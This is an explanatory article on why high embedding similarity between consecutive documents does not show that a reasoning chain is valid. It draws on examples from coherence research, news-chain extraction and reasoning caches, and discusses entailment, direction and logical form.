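# Why Embedding Similarity Between Consecutive Documents Does Not Show That a Reasoning Chain Is Logical

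## What does embedding similarity measure, and what makes a chain of documents logical?

A reasoning chain is an ordered set of texts offered as premises, intermediate steps and a conclusion. Question-answering systems assemble such chains from documents to explain why an answer is correct. Some checks of these chains use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways get vectors that are close together. One check that takes little compute compares the embedding of each document with that of the next and treats high similarity throughout the chain as a sign of good reasoning. Whether this check works depends on what embedding similarity measures and what makes a chain logical.

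The two chains used as examples throughout come from *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020), a study of explanations for answers to multiple-choice questions. The first answers the question of what can cause a forest fire: static electricity can cause sparks, and sparks can start a forest fire, so static electricity can cause a forest fire. The paper presents this chain as valid. The second answers the question of what eats krill and plankton: whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, and sponges contain microscopic animals, so sponges eat krill and plankton. This chain is invalid, even though its conclusion is the right answer. A good chain for the same conclusion is that filter feeders eat krill and plankton, and sponges are filter feeders.

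### From text to vector

The idea behind embeddings goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with counts from Wikipedia. "Digital" occurs near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times. "Information" occurs near "computer" 3,325 times and near "pie" 5 times, while "cherry" occurs near "computer" only twice and near "pie" 442 times. Each word's two counts form a vector, and the vectors for "digital" and "information" point in much the same direction, while the vector for "cherry" points in a different one.

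Modern word embeddings replace the long row of counts with 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. In word2vec, a well-known method, a program starts with random vectors and reads a large body of text. Each time it finds "apricot" beside "jam", it moves their vectors closer together and moves the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few random words, such as "Tolstoy".

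To embed a whole text, an encoder (the neural network that produces the embedding) splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that depends on the other tokens. It then either averages these vectors or uses the vector of a special token that represents the entire text. The result is a single vector, whether the text is a sentence or a long document.

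Most encoders in current use then go through contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as the dominant recipe: pull the embeddings of paired texts together and push the others apart. Suppose a batch contains many pairs. For one text, let s⁺ be the similarity between its embedding and its partner's, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be its similarities to all the candidate partners in the batch, the true one included. The training loss for that text is

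loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a small constant that controls how harshly near-misses count. Take τ = 0.1 and three candidates. If the true partner has similarity 0.8 and the two strangers 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.008. Swap the first two values, so that a stranger sits at 0.8 and the true partner at 0.3, and the loss jumps to about 5. The training program adjusts the encoder to bring such losses down, over a very large number of batches.

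What counts as close therefore depends on which texts the trainers paired. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of ancient languages, pairs each sentence with itself, encoding it twice with different random parts of the network switched off. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) pairs two sentences that summarise the same scientific abstract. *StaRSE* (2026), which builds compact embeddings for Russian, includes neighbouring sentences among its pairs, and its loss runs in both directions, using each sentence in turn as the starting point. The loss pulls neighbouring sentences together whether one states a conclusion that follows from the other, adds a detail, or merely continues the subject. Trainers could choose pairs on logical grounds, but none of these three methods does so.

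### Cosine similarity and consecutive similarity

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of each number in a multiplied by the number in the same position in b. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones.

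An encoder that gave each text only two numbers might map "static electricity can cause sparks" to (3, 4) and "sparks can start a forest fire" to (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If "sponges are filter feeders" maps to (−4, 3), its dot product with the first vector is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is also 0. Doubling the second vector to (8, 6) leaves its cosine with the first at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction.

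A high cosine can reflect more than one kind of closeness. Jurafsky and Martin separate similarity from relatedness. Coffee and a cup have almost no features in common, but they belong to the same everyday event, and texts about one often mention the other. Researchers test embeddings against human ratings that also cover both kinds of closeness. On the standard scale for sentence similarity, set out in full in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), 5 means that two sentences are completely equivalent, 1 that they are not equivalent but share a topic, and 0 that their topics differ. No point on the scale means "the second follows from the first". *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), a public contest on this scale, drew sentences from a collection whose pairs were already labelled for entailment, but made new pairs because entailment is a strong cue for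 relatedness and the old labels could have revealed the scores. Entailment and relatedness often occur together, which is much of the reason the similarity check looks plausible.

The reliability of a cosine score also depends on the encoder. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) divides nineteen encoders into those whose training prepared them for comparison by cosine and those, such as BERT and GPT-2, whose training did not. For the second group, cosine can mislead badly. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) made two embeddings of the same sentence, one by averaging the tokens and one from the special token. In two of their four models, the two vectors were almost at right angles. With one of those two models, Electra, both vectors still performed about equally well on tests of grammar and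 meaning. None of the four models was a contrastively trained embedder, so the finding is more a warning about the choice of encoder than evidence against cosine in general.

Even suitable encoders may use only a small part of the similarity scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that scores for related texts, including texts with opposite sentiments on the same subject, typically fall within a band 0.05 to 0.10 wide. A cosine of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

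Consecutive similarity is the cosine similarity of each document in a chain with the next. A chain of n documents yields n − 1 values, and the commonest summary is their mean:

mean consecutive similarity = [cos(d₁, d₂) + cos(d₂, d₃) + … + cos(dₙ₋₁, dₙ)] / (n − 1)

Jurafsky and Martin give this formula, with sentences in place of documents, as a measure of a text's coherence. The alternative is to use the minimum similarity, on the reasoning that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Either score can be compared with a threshold, and the chain fails if the score is lower. Suppose four documents have consecutive similarities of 0.82, 0.78 and 0.35. The mean is 0.65 and the minimum is 0.35, so with a threshold of 0.6 the chain passes if the mean is used but fails if the minimum is used.

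### Entailment, validity and soundness

In logic, premises entail a conclusion when it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true, which is closer to the sponge example. Consider this argument: all popes live at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; therefore John Paul II is a pope. Every statement was true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because someone else, such as a gardener, could live at the Vatican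 without being a pope.

On this account, an argument's validity depends on its form, which is what remains when letters replace the words for particular things. The form of an ordinary document is seldom enough to make its reasoning valid. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" has the form "x is F, so x is not G", which is not valid in general. Some logicians repair it by adding an unstated premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. The forest-fire chain also needs an extra premise. It is logically possible that static electricity causes only weak sparks and that only strong ones start forest fires, so a careful logician would ask for a premise that rules this out.

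Researchers who work on language mostly do not require formal validity. Jhamtani and Clark call a chain valid if it entails its conclusion, meaning that a person would reasonably conclude it from the chain. The forest-fire chain is valid in this sense, which is also what "valid" means in most studies of natural text. Validity in this sense depends on content as well as form, as Jhamtani and Clark found when they replaced repeated nouns with letters. The pattern "X contains Y, and Z are in X, so Z are in Y" looks acceptable when cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells. But it fails when smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog, because the particulates are not in the ozone.

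Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, propose a stricter definition than the everyday one, on which one text entails another when a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the second states from what the first states. It is not enough that the reader would be justified in thinking the second text is probably true. If John has bought one ticket in a million-ticket raffle, he has almost certainly lost, but "John entered the raffle" does not entail "John lost", because someone wins and it may be John.

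Their definition has two consequences for chains. First, everyday entailment is not transitive, so A may entail B and B may entail C although A does not entail C. Their example is a long mathematical proof in which every step is trivial, but no ordinary reader could get from the axioms straight to the theorem. Second, everyday entailment is not monotonic, which means that added text can cancel a conclusion. "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, but not if an earlier sentence says that he has once again forgotten his alarm and missed the start of a meeting. Strict entailment is transitive, and adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid.

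### Logical and topical coherence

A chain is logically coherent when each step is entailed by the premises and earlier steps it relies on. The forest-fire chain has one step to check, from the two facts to the conclusion, and neither fact entails the conclusion alone.

The failure of transitivity does less harm here than one might expect, because the chain in the long proof gives readers the steps that a direct leap would skip. Accumulated doubt is a more serious problem. If a looser standard allows steps that are only very likely, say 95 per cent probable given the steps before them, the chance that ten such steps all hold is about 60 per cent. A chain can therefore look fine at every link and still give its conclusion only weak support.

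A chain is topically coherent when its documents stay on related subjects. Jurafsky and Martin describe topically coherent texts as ones whose nearby sentences are about the same topic and use the same or similar vocabulary. The sponge chain has strong topical coherence. Its first fact shares "animals" with the second, the second shares "sponges" with the conclusion, and the conclusion repeats "eat krill and plankton" from the first. The forest-fire chain has similar overlap, with "sparks" linking the two facts and "forest fire" linking the second fact to the conclusion. A reader who knew only which words recurred where would have little reason to prefer one chain to the other.

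"Coherence" has other meanings in linguistics, and few of them are logical. "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference" is coherent because the second sentence gives a reason for the first. If the second sentence said that she likes spinach, the pair would no longer be coherent. But even in the coherent pair, neither sentence entails the other. A study's claim that a score measures coherence may therefore well be correct without showing anything about entailment.

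### What it takes to certify a chain

Certifying a chain means showing that it is logically coherent, either with no errors or with a known error rate low enough to be useful. A proof checker can certify arguments written in its own language without error, because it checks every step against fixed rules. A statistical score could in principle certify chains with a known, low error rate. However, most of the evidence about similarity scores is about whether valid chains tend to score higher than invalid ones, which is a weaker property.

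The usual measure of that tendency is the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of valid chains that pass against the share of invalid chains that pass, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen valid chain scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose five valid chains score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, and five invalid ones score 0.75, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. The top three valid chains score higher than all five invalid ones, the fourth scores higher than four of them, and the last scores higher than two. The valid chain therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.84. With a threshold of 0.65, four valid chains and one invalid chain pass, so 80 per cent of the chains that pass are valid.

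The share of passing chains that are valid also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all chains that are valid. In the example, the base rate was one half. If instead only 100 of 1,000 chains are valid and the score behaves as before, four fifths of the valid chains pass, which is 80, and one fifth of the invalid ones, which is 180. Only 31 per cent of the 260 passing chains are then valid. The AUC is still 0.84, because it compares valid chains with invalid ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. Low base rates also occur in real collections. In the collection that supplied the two example chains, 25,947 of 98,780 candidates were valid, about 26 per cent, and in a smaller one from the same paper the figure was 9.5 per cent.

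Even when a score's AUC is below 1, a high enough score might still show that a chain is valid. In the example, no invalid chain scores above 0.75, and a user who accepted only the top three chains would have made no mistakes. But ten chains are far too few to support such a rule. That would require a large sample of chains like the ones the user will meet, and some assurance that future chains will stay similar. If a writer or program chose documents in order to score well, the error rate measured on the sample would no longer apply. A checker that verifies each step avoids this problem because it relies only on the chain being checked, not on statistics about other chains.

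### Which texts the cosine compares

Studies that report "embedding similarity" for a chain may differ in which texts they compared. Consecutive similarity compares each document with the next, for example a fact about static electricity with a fact about sparks and forests. A high value suggests that the chain stays on its subject from one document to the next.

Search engines compare the question with a document to find texts that might help with an answer. "What can cause a forest fire?" should be close to the fact about sparks and forests, and perhaps less close to the fact about static electricity, which mentions neither forests nor fires. A document can be far from the question and still be necessary to answer it. Jhamtani and Clark's example is the question of whether a suit of armour conducts electricity. The missing fact is what armour is made of, but the question does not mention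 materials. Question-to-document similarities may also be on a different scale from document-to-document similarities, because some encoders embed questions and documents differently, as *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* notes.

Comparing the answer with its source tests whether the answer keeps to what the documents state. In the sponge chain, the source might be the sentence about whales. Its embedding would probably be close to the answer's because both contain the phrase "eat krill and plankton", although the sentence is about a different animal. When a chain ends with its own conclusion, the last consecutive comparison is also of this kind, since it compares the answer with the final document. The other comparisons are between documents, and a result about how well answers match their sources does not show how well documents follow from each other.

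## Who has used similarity between neighbouring documents to judge a chain?

The formula for mean consecutive similarity that Jurafsky and Martin give comes from research on reading. Psychologists had found that people remember a text better when it keeps returning to the same things from clause to clause. To measure this, researchers split the text by hand into propositions, roughly one per clause, and counted how often they referred to the same people or objects, which could take days for a long text. In *The measurement of textual coherence with latent semantic analysis*, Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998) used cosines instead. Other researchers have since applied similar scores to chains of separate documents and to the steps of machine-written reasoning.

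### Predicting what readers will understand

Latent semantic analysis is an older way of making embeddings. It counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a collection, then uses singular value decomposition to compress the table of counts, usually to between 100 and 300 numbers per word. *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research* (Foltz, 1996) gives the example of "Nashville" and "warship", which get similar vectors because texts about the Panama Canal use them in similar contexts. One sentence has the U.S.S. Nashville arriving in Colon harbour, and another has a warship in the same harbour. Two passages can therefore have a high cosine even if they have no words in common.

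The score was meant to predict comprehension. Foltz and colleagues took texts from two earlier studies in which researchers had varied the texts' coherence and tested how well people understood them. The cosine between adjoining segments predicted the effect of coherence on comprehension better than a count of shared terms did.

Foltz's 1996 article gives figures for one such experiment. Other researchers had written four versions of a text about heart disease. They replaced pronouns with nouns and added descriptive detail to raise its local coherence. They added headings and sentences that linked paragraphs to raise its coherence on a larger scale. The table shows the mean cosine between adjacent sentences in each version, computed with latent semantic analysis and, separately, from word overlap alone.

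| Local coherence | Larger-scale coherence | Latent semantic analysis | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.177 | 0.155 |
| Low | High | 0.205 | 0.150 |
| High | Low | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| High | High | 0.242 | 0.162 |

The values from latent semantic analysis rise with coherence and account for 85 per cent of the variation in readers' average comprehension across the four versions, while those from word overlap hardly change. But with only four points, chance alone would produce a positive correlation at least this strong nearly 4 per cent of the time. The experimenters also varied how much the text helped readers connect one sentence with the next, but did not turn good explanations into bad ones, so the experiment does not show whether the cosine would fall if someone did.

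The link between similarity and readers' judgements can reverse when the texts differ in subject and author. Bestgen, Lories and Thewissen (2010), in *Using latent semantic analysis to measure coherence in essays*, collected 223 argumentative essays by French-, German- and Spanish-speaking learners of English. Two professional examiners graded each one for cohesion and coherence. Essays with a higher mean cosine between neighbouring sentences tended to get lower grades, with a correlation of −0.36. An essay on crime with the lowest possible grade had a mean cosine of 0.36, while one on British attitudes to nudity with the highest grade had a mean cosine of 0.06. The crime essay repeated a few words such as "crimes" and "penalties", whereas the other moved from a BBC interview to a welcome talk at a Welsh university. Variety of vocabulary explains much of the effect, but a correlation of −0.15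 remained after controlling for this. The examiners also gave credit for linking words and good organisation, which a cosine between sentences does not measure.

R Documentation's *coherence {LSAfun}*, the manual page for a function in the statistics language R, still calls the mean similarity between a text's consecutive sentences its "global coherence". According to the page, a sentence can be a single word, so the list "court, judge, lawyer" would get a coherence score even though it makes no claim that could follow from another.

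Putra and Tokunaga also compute coherence scores from cosine similarity, linking each sentence either to the one before it or to the sentences most similar to it. They test the scores on two standard tasks: telling a text from a shuffled copy, and putting a removed sentence back in its place. In both tasks the correct answer is the author's original order, which can be good even when the reasoning is invalid.

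### Chains of news articles

*Connecting the Dots Between News Articles* (Shahaf and Guestrin, 2011) describes a program meant to help people who have lost track of a long news story. The reader picks two articles, and the program looks for a chain of articles, in date order, that leads from one to the other.

"Connecting the Dots Between News Articles" tests an obvious way to build a chain between two articles, which is to link similar articles and take the shortest path. Its example starts with a January 1998 article about the former intern in President Clinton's alleged affair and ends with a November 2000 article about the disputed presidential vote in Florida. The articles in between cover a ruling against Microsoft, which company would be the next Microsoft, a Palestinian plan to sell bonds on European markets, and Clinton watching a Palestinian vote. Each transition looks reasonable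 by itself. The first two articles are about courts, the next pair share Microsoft, and the remaining links are markets, Palestinians and voting. But the chain as a whole has no theme, and the paper compares it to a stream of consciousness.

They contrast it with a chain that runs from Clinton's admission, impeachment and acquittal, through Al Gore's attempt to distance himself from Clinton, to the election. In this chain, words such as "Clinton" and "Lewinsky" recur over long stretches, while most words in the Microsoft chain appear in only two neighbouring articles.

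Shahaf and Guestrin arrived at a definition of coherence that favours the impeachment chain by starting with a very simple one and repairing its faults. It treats each article as a set of words and counts the words that neighbours share:

coherence = minᵢ |dᵢ ∩ dᵢ₊₁|

Here dᵢ is the i-th article, and the minimum is the score of the weakest transition. A chain whose transitions share 12, 9 and 2 words scores 2. One fault is that all words count equally. The first two articles of the Microsoft chain share both "judge" and "page", but "judge" matters more. Another is that a relevant word may be missing from an article. An article that mentions a lawyer and a court has something to do with prosecution even if it never uses the word "prosecution".

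To deal with both faults, the authors replaced the count with a measure of each word's influence:

coherence = minᵢ Σ influence(dᵢ, dᵢ₊₁ | w), summed over all words w

The program builds a network that connects every article to the words in it, with heavier connections for words that matter more to the article. A walker starts at article dᵢ and moves at random between articles and words, occasionally returning to the start. The share of time it spends at the next article, dᵢ₊₁, measures how closely the two are connected. The program then makes the word w a dead end and repeats the calculation. The influence of w is how much the share falls. If the word "judge" is the only route between the two articles, making it a dead end reduces the share to zero. A word can also have influence without appearing in either article, because the walk may pass through other articles that contain it.

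One test started with an article reporting that the judge in the O. J. Simpson trial had lifted a ban on live television coverage. Word influences were generally higher for an article about DNA evidence in the trial than for one about the Super Bowl. "Defense" was influential for both because the term is used in both law and football.

This version still scores every transition separately, so a chain can wander from topic to topic, or go back and forth between two of them, without losing any points. The authors' remedy was to let only "active" words count:

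coherence = max over activation patterns of minᵢ Σ influence(dᵢ, dᵢ₊₁ | w), summed over words active in both articles

The program chooses which words are active and where, within limits on how many can be active in total and at each transition. Each word can be active for only one continuous stretch. Suppose, to simplify, that each of the five transitions in the Microsoft chain depended on a different word and the total limit was three words. At least two transitions would have no active word, and the chain would score zero. In the impeachment chain, "Clinton" alone could cover most of the transitions. In the full version, a word can be partly active, with a value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier to solve.

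The user study had eighteen participants and used New York Times and Reuters coverage of stories such as the Enron scandal and the September 11 attacks. Participants first rated, from 1 to 5, how well they knew a story that connected two given articles. They then read pairs of chains without knowing which method had produced which, said which chain was more coherent, relevant or redundant, and rated their knowledge again. The study measured how much of the gap to 5 each person closed, so going from 2 to 4 counted as two thirds. On every story except Enron, participants closed more of the gap with the new method's chains than with those of its competitors, which included the shortest path. The new method's chains also got the best ratings for coherence, especially on stories that passed through several different events.

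These results support the claim that the measure matches what readers perceive as coherent. They also count against the simpler check, because linking similar neighbours gave worse results even for storytelling. But the gap was in how well people thought they knew the story. *Automatic Generation of Issue Maps* (Shahaf, 2012) later combined several chains into "metro maps" and counted how many questions people answered correctly over time. The maps became more useful as the task became more complex, which is better evidence that readers learned something.

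Neither study tested whether one article logically follows from another, and there was no reason to. Even the impeachment chain is not an argument, since Clinton's acquittal does not entail a recount in Florida. Shahaf and Guestrin write of forming "a logical, coherent story", but they tested whether a reader could follow the course of events.

### The path with the strongest weakest link

Later systems use embeddings in place of words. Narrative Maps, which Keith Norambuena and Mitra published in 2021, arranges a collection of documents into a network of storylines and balances the coherence of each storyline against coverage of the collection's topics. German, Keith and North (2025), in *Narrative Trails*, borrow its coherence formula to find the best chain between two chosen documents:

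coherence(u, v) = √(S × T)

S is the angular similarity between vectors u and v, 1 − arccos(cos(u, v))/π. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, so the angle between them is about 16 degrees and S is 0.91. Vectors at a right angle have a cosine of 0 but an S of 0.5.

The program sorts the documents into clusters and gives each document a probability of belonging to each cluster. T, the topic similarity, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two documents' probabilities differ. T is 1 when the probabilities are identical. If S is 0.91 and T is 0.64, the coherence is √(0.91 × 0.64), or about 0.76. S and T both measure shared content. The coherence is the same whichever document comes first, so the program relies on publication dates to put news articles in order.

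The program then looks for the path whose weakest link is strongest, rather than the path with the highest average similarity. This guards against a single bad jump, but many small changes of subject can still add up to a large one. German and colleagues count it as a strength that, with enough data, their method can find smooth transitions between unrelated documents. This is useful for exploring an archive, but it also means that a high-scoring chain between two documents is weak evidence that they are related.

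The method shortens repetitive chains in a way that would be a serious fault in a checker of arguments. The program examines each set of three consecutive documents and removes the middle one if the outer two are similar enough to each other. By default, their coherence must be no more than 0.2 below the geometric mean of the two original links. Suppose that both links in the forest-fire chain have a coherence of 0.8, and that the first fact and the conclusion have a coherence of 0.7. The program would then delete the second fact, that sparks can start a forest fire, even though the conclusion depends on it. The deletion would do little harm in a news storyline, where the reader mainly wants to avoid repetition.

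The evaluation compared Narrative Trails with other ways of choosing a path. One set of comparisons used 10,607 routes that people had taken in Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to click from one Wikipedia page to another in as few steps as possible. The weakest link averaged 0.709 for Narrative Trails, 0.558 for the shortest path and 0.419 for the human players. On 540 news articles, it averaged 0.689 for Narrative Trails and 0.499 for a simplified version of Narrative Maps, with similar gaps on two collections of research papers. Narrative Trails is built to maximise this number, so its lead is unsurprising.

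German and colleagues also measured how closely the chains resembled the human routes. Narrative Trails did better than the shortest path on average cosine similarity (0.788 against 0.742) but worse on a measure of distance. Neither measure uses the coherence formula, but both use embeddings of the same documents, so they are not fully independent checks. No one rated the chains for coherence, and German and colleagues suggest a user study as future work.

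They also present a storyline, which they describe as focused on cause and effect, that starts with the first reported death from the new coronavirus and ends with airlines cancelling flights to China. The description is fair, but the causal link comes from the events and from what readers know about epidemics. The formula contains no term for causation, so two articles about the same outbreak could score just as high even if neither reported event had caused the other.

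### Steering a chain towards an agenda

Narrative Trails always gives the same result for the same two documents, and users cannot ask for a different perspective. In *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction*, Keith-Norambuena, Rojas-Córdova and colleagues (2026) let the user describe one in a sentence, such as "Cuban regime violently suppressing protesters". At each step, the program picks the five most coherent candidates for the next article, and a language model ranks them by how well they advance this agenda. They used a language model because matching keywords is often not enough. For example, a report of arrests or mass trials supports the agenda about suppression even if the words "violently suppressing" never appear in it. The model receives only the articles' titles and is instructed to judge which candidates suit the agenda and lead towards the final article. It is not asked to judge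 whether a candidate follows from the articles before it.

The test used 418 articles about the 2021 protests in Cuba, with 64 pairs of endpoints and six agendas. Two other language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1, scored the chains from 1 to 10. On agendas that required some inference, the new method scored 5.25 for alignment with the agenda, compared with 4.78 for keyword matching. Keyword matching did slightly better when the agenda's words appeared in the articles. Coherence averaged 6.19 with steering, slightly below the 6.33 for the original Narrative Trails method.

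The judges rated "coherence" on logical flow, chronology and completeness as well as thematic consistency. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because the judges were instructed that most narratives should score between 4 and 7, and the correlation between the two judges' coherence scores was only 0.53. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues plan a human evaluation.

Coherence and alignment were only weakly correlated (about 0.10), so a high coherence score gives a reader almost no indication of how well a chain supports the agenda behind it. The same archive and endpoints could produce one coherent chain about a crackdown and another about an uprising for freedom. Agendas that contradicted the coverage, such as one about the government's continuing popularity, scored between 2.2 and 2.5 for alignment whichever method chose the articles. The paper takes this as confirmation that steering cannot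 fabricate a story the sources do not support. But in an archive with enough articles on both sides, a program could presumably find a coherent chain for either. The paper also warns that people could misuse the method to build misleading narratives from selected documents.

### Recombining the steps of a reasoning chain

A storyline can be useful despite gaps, but gaps matter more when a program uses similarity to assemble the reasoning itself, as in a simulation of how people move around a city. A language model reasons step by step about where each resident would go during the day, and simulating a million residents for one day can cost more than $1,000. In *Mobility-Aware Cache Framework for Scalable LLM-Based Human Mobility Simulation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce this cost by storing steps from earlier runs and combining them into new chains.

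The simplest way to do this is to embed the current step and the stored ones, and join two steps whenever their similarity exceeds a threshold. This uses the consecutive-similarity check to build chains. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong. On Saturday 2 November 2019, a 28-year-old woman gets home at half past midnight after an evening with friends. At ten she goes for a walk in a park near her home, and at four she goes to an area about 3 km from her workplace to shop for an upcoming holiday.

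The steps read fluently and are all about an ordinary day out. But there is no holiday near that date, and the last distance is measured from her workplace, although she has spent the day at or near home. The false holiday is the clearer error, because the distance could be accurate but irrelevant. Yan and colleagues give only this example and no error rate for the simple method, so we don't know how often it fails this way.

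Their own method still uses similarity, but it compares each candidate for the next step with one generated by a language model. The language model generates this step from the person's profile, the date and all the steps so far. The method stores steps as vectors and uses the similarity scores to train a second model, the evaluator, to score candidates. In the shopping example, a language model that took account of the date would be less likely to generate a step about a holiday, so the faulty candidate would probably score lower. The comparison can therefore reflect information that a comparison with the previous step alone leaves out. However, if the language model would have made the same mistake, a candidate that repeats it gets a high score.

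## Why can a high score not show that a step follows?

A better encoder would prevent some errors like the invented holiday in the simulation of city life. Others would remain with any encoder or threshold, because they come from how the score is calculated and from what it means for one statement to follow from others.

### Direction

Suppose three short documents form the chain "Fido is a spaniel, so Fido is a dog, so Fido is a mammal." Both steps follow from the meanings of the words. In reverse order, the chain becomes "Fido is a mammal, so Fido is a dog, so Fido is a spaniel." Neither step follows, because a mammal may be a horse and a dog may be a poodle.

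The cosine of two vectors is the same whichever comes first. Suppose it is 0.85 for the spaniel and dog sentences and 0.80 for the dog and mammal sentences. The valid chain then has the values 0.85 and 0.80, and the invalid one has 0.80 and 0.85. Both have a mean of 0.825, a minimum of 0.80 and a product of 0.68. Any summary that ignores the order of the values gives the two chains the same score, with any encoder that gives a sentence the same vector wherever it appears in the chain. Including the similarity between the first and last sentences would not help, because that is symmetric too.

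Giving later links more weight would break the tie, but only by giving a higher score to whichever chain has its more similar pair at the end. The position of that pair is irrelevant to whether the chain is logical.

Some entailments run both ways, as between "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Ana". Others run only one way. "Buddy is a bird" follows from "Buddy is a crow", but not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic* explains that the mathematician Bernard Bolzano distinguished these cases in his 1837 theory of logical consequence, and it calls the first equivalence and the second unilateral deducibility. A symmetric score has the same value in both directions, so it cannot show that an entailment runs only one way.

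If a test set consisted of one-way chains like Fido's and their reversals, the valid and invalid groups would have identical scores, and the AUC would be 0.5 (counting ties as half). The argument does not cover chains that go wrong in other ways, or encoders that give a text one vector as a premise and a different one as a conclusion.

### Premises that work together

The conclusion of the forest-fire chain needs both the fact about static electricity and the fact about forest fires. Bolzano called a conclusion exactly deducible when it follows from a set of premises but no longer follows if any of them is left out. Consecutive similarity compares the two facts with each other, although neither is supposed to follow from the other. It then compares the conclusion with only the fact about forest fires, never with both facts together.

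If someone replaces the fact about static electricity with "sparks can start a house fire", the conclusion about static electricity has no support. The cosine between the last two documents stays the same because neither has changed, and the cosine between the first two probably rises because they now share nearly all their words. If it does, the broken chain outscores the good one. With any encoder, if the last two documents stay fixed, every opening document with the same cosine to the next document produces the same score, whether or not it contributes to the conclusion.

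The mismatch between neighbouring pairs and inferences grows as an argument gets longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that arguments can be chained, so if C follows from A and B, and E follows from C and D, then E follows from A, B and D. Written out as A, B, C, D, E, this argument has four neighbouring pairs but only two inferences. C is an intermediate conclusion and D is a new premise, so they may have little in common even though E follows from them together. A low cosine similarity between them would count against the chain without indicating a flaw in its logic.

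In most logics, the order of premises A and B does not affect whether conclusion C follows. But swapping them changes the score, which then measures the similarity between A and C instead of B and C. The same argument can therefore pass a threshold with its premises in one order and fail it in the other.

An obvious fix is to embed all the premises of a step as one text and compare that embedding with the conclusion's. This compares the right texts, but whether their cosine similarity is evidence of validity depends on what information the embeddings encode.

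### Form and content

The argument "Ana is a lawyer; all the lawyers voted for the plan; so Ana voted for the plan" is valid. So is "the kettle is a gift; all the gifts came by post; so the kettle came by post", which has almost nothing in common with the first argument except its form. Changing "all" to "some of" in the first argument hardly changes its subject but makes it invalid, because Ana may be one of the lawyers who voted against the plan. Changing the first premise to "Ana is not a lawyer" would also make it invalid.

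Bolzano built his definition on this kind of replacement. He treated some parts of the statements as variable and asked what happens when others take their place. A conclusion is deducible from premises, with respect to the chosen parts, when two conditions hold:

1. at least one replacement makes the premises and the conclusion all true;
2. every replacement that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true.

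In one of his examples, the premises are that every i is a j and that every j is a k. It follows that every i is a k, whatever the three letters stand for. Most modern logics allow any conclusion to follow from a contradiction, but the first condition does not.

Alfred Tarski's 1936 definition, the ancestor of the one logicians now use, varies the meanings of words rather than replacing the words. A conclusion follows if no interpretation of the non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Tarski rejected word replacement because a language may have too few words to reveal a bad argument. Suppose a language's only name is "Ana" and its only predicates are "is a lawyer" and "voted", both true of her. No replacement could give "Ana is a lawyer, so Ana voted" a true premise and a false conclusion, so this bad argument would count as valid. Bolzano largely escaped this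 problem because he replaced ideas, not words, and assumed that there was an idea for every object.

On either account, a formally valid argument stays valid when its subject changes, as long as the logical words stay the same. But embedding models are trained to place texts about the same subject close together, so replacing "lawyers" with "kettles" moves the vectors a long way, while replacing "all" with "some of" may move them very little.

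Everyday inferences also depend on what particular words mean, as when we infer from "Juan is a bachelor" that he is not married. Bolzano's definition allows for this by letting the reader choose which parts may vary. The substitution argument therefore proves only that subject matter alone cannot determine whether a step follows, since two steps about the same things can differ in validity. It does not prove that subject matter is irrelevant.

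Small logical words such as "not" do affect an encoder's vectors, but similarity can remain high when one is added. *ALEE* (2026), which tests embedding models in many languages on sentences with small changes of meaning, found that explicit negation was the easiest change to detect. Swapped roles, antonyms and replacements by a more general word were harder, and no model was perfect. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that embed images and text together. Adding "not" to a phrase shifted its vector by 31 per cent of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The paper concludes that the vectors do contain negation and that the problem is reading them by similarity. If two vectors of length 1 are 0.31 apart, their cosine similarity is still 0.95.

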